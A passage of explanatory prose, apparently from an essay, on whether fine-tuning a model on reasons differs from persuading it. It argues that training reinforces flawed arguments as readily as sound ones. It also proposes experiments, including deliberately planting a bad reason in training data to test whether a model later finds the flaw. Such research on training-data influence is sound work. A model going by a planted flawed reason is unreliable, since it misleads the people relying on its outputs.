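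But training a model on reasons differs from persuading it with them, because fine-tuning makes the example text more likely whether the argument in it is good or bad. Sol's proof changed Priya's mind because she could check each step. If engineers trained a model on the version in which Sol forgets to add 1, the same procedure would push the model toward repeating the mistake. A capable model might learn sound arguments more easily because they fit what it already knows, but these experiments didn't test that.

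They also measured how the models behaved, not how well the models could criticize what they had learned. A direct test would train two models on the same rule, one with reasons and one without, and compare how well they recognized cases where the rule shouldn't apply. Researchers could also plant a bad reason in the training data and check whether the model could later find the flaw and stop relying on that reason.

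A model that found such a flaw might set the bad reason aside in one conversation, but it usually can't change its own weights, so the habit would return in the next. Unlike a grown child, who can leave home and practice being different, the model would have to persuade its developer to retrain it.
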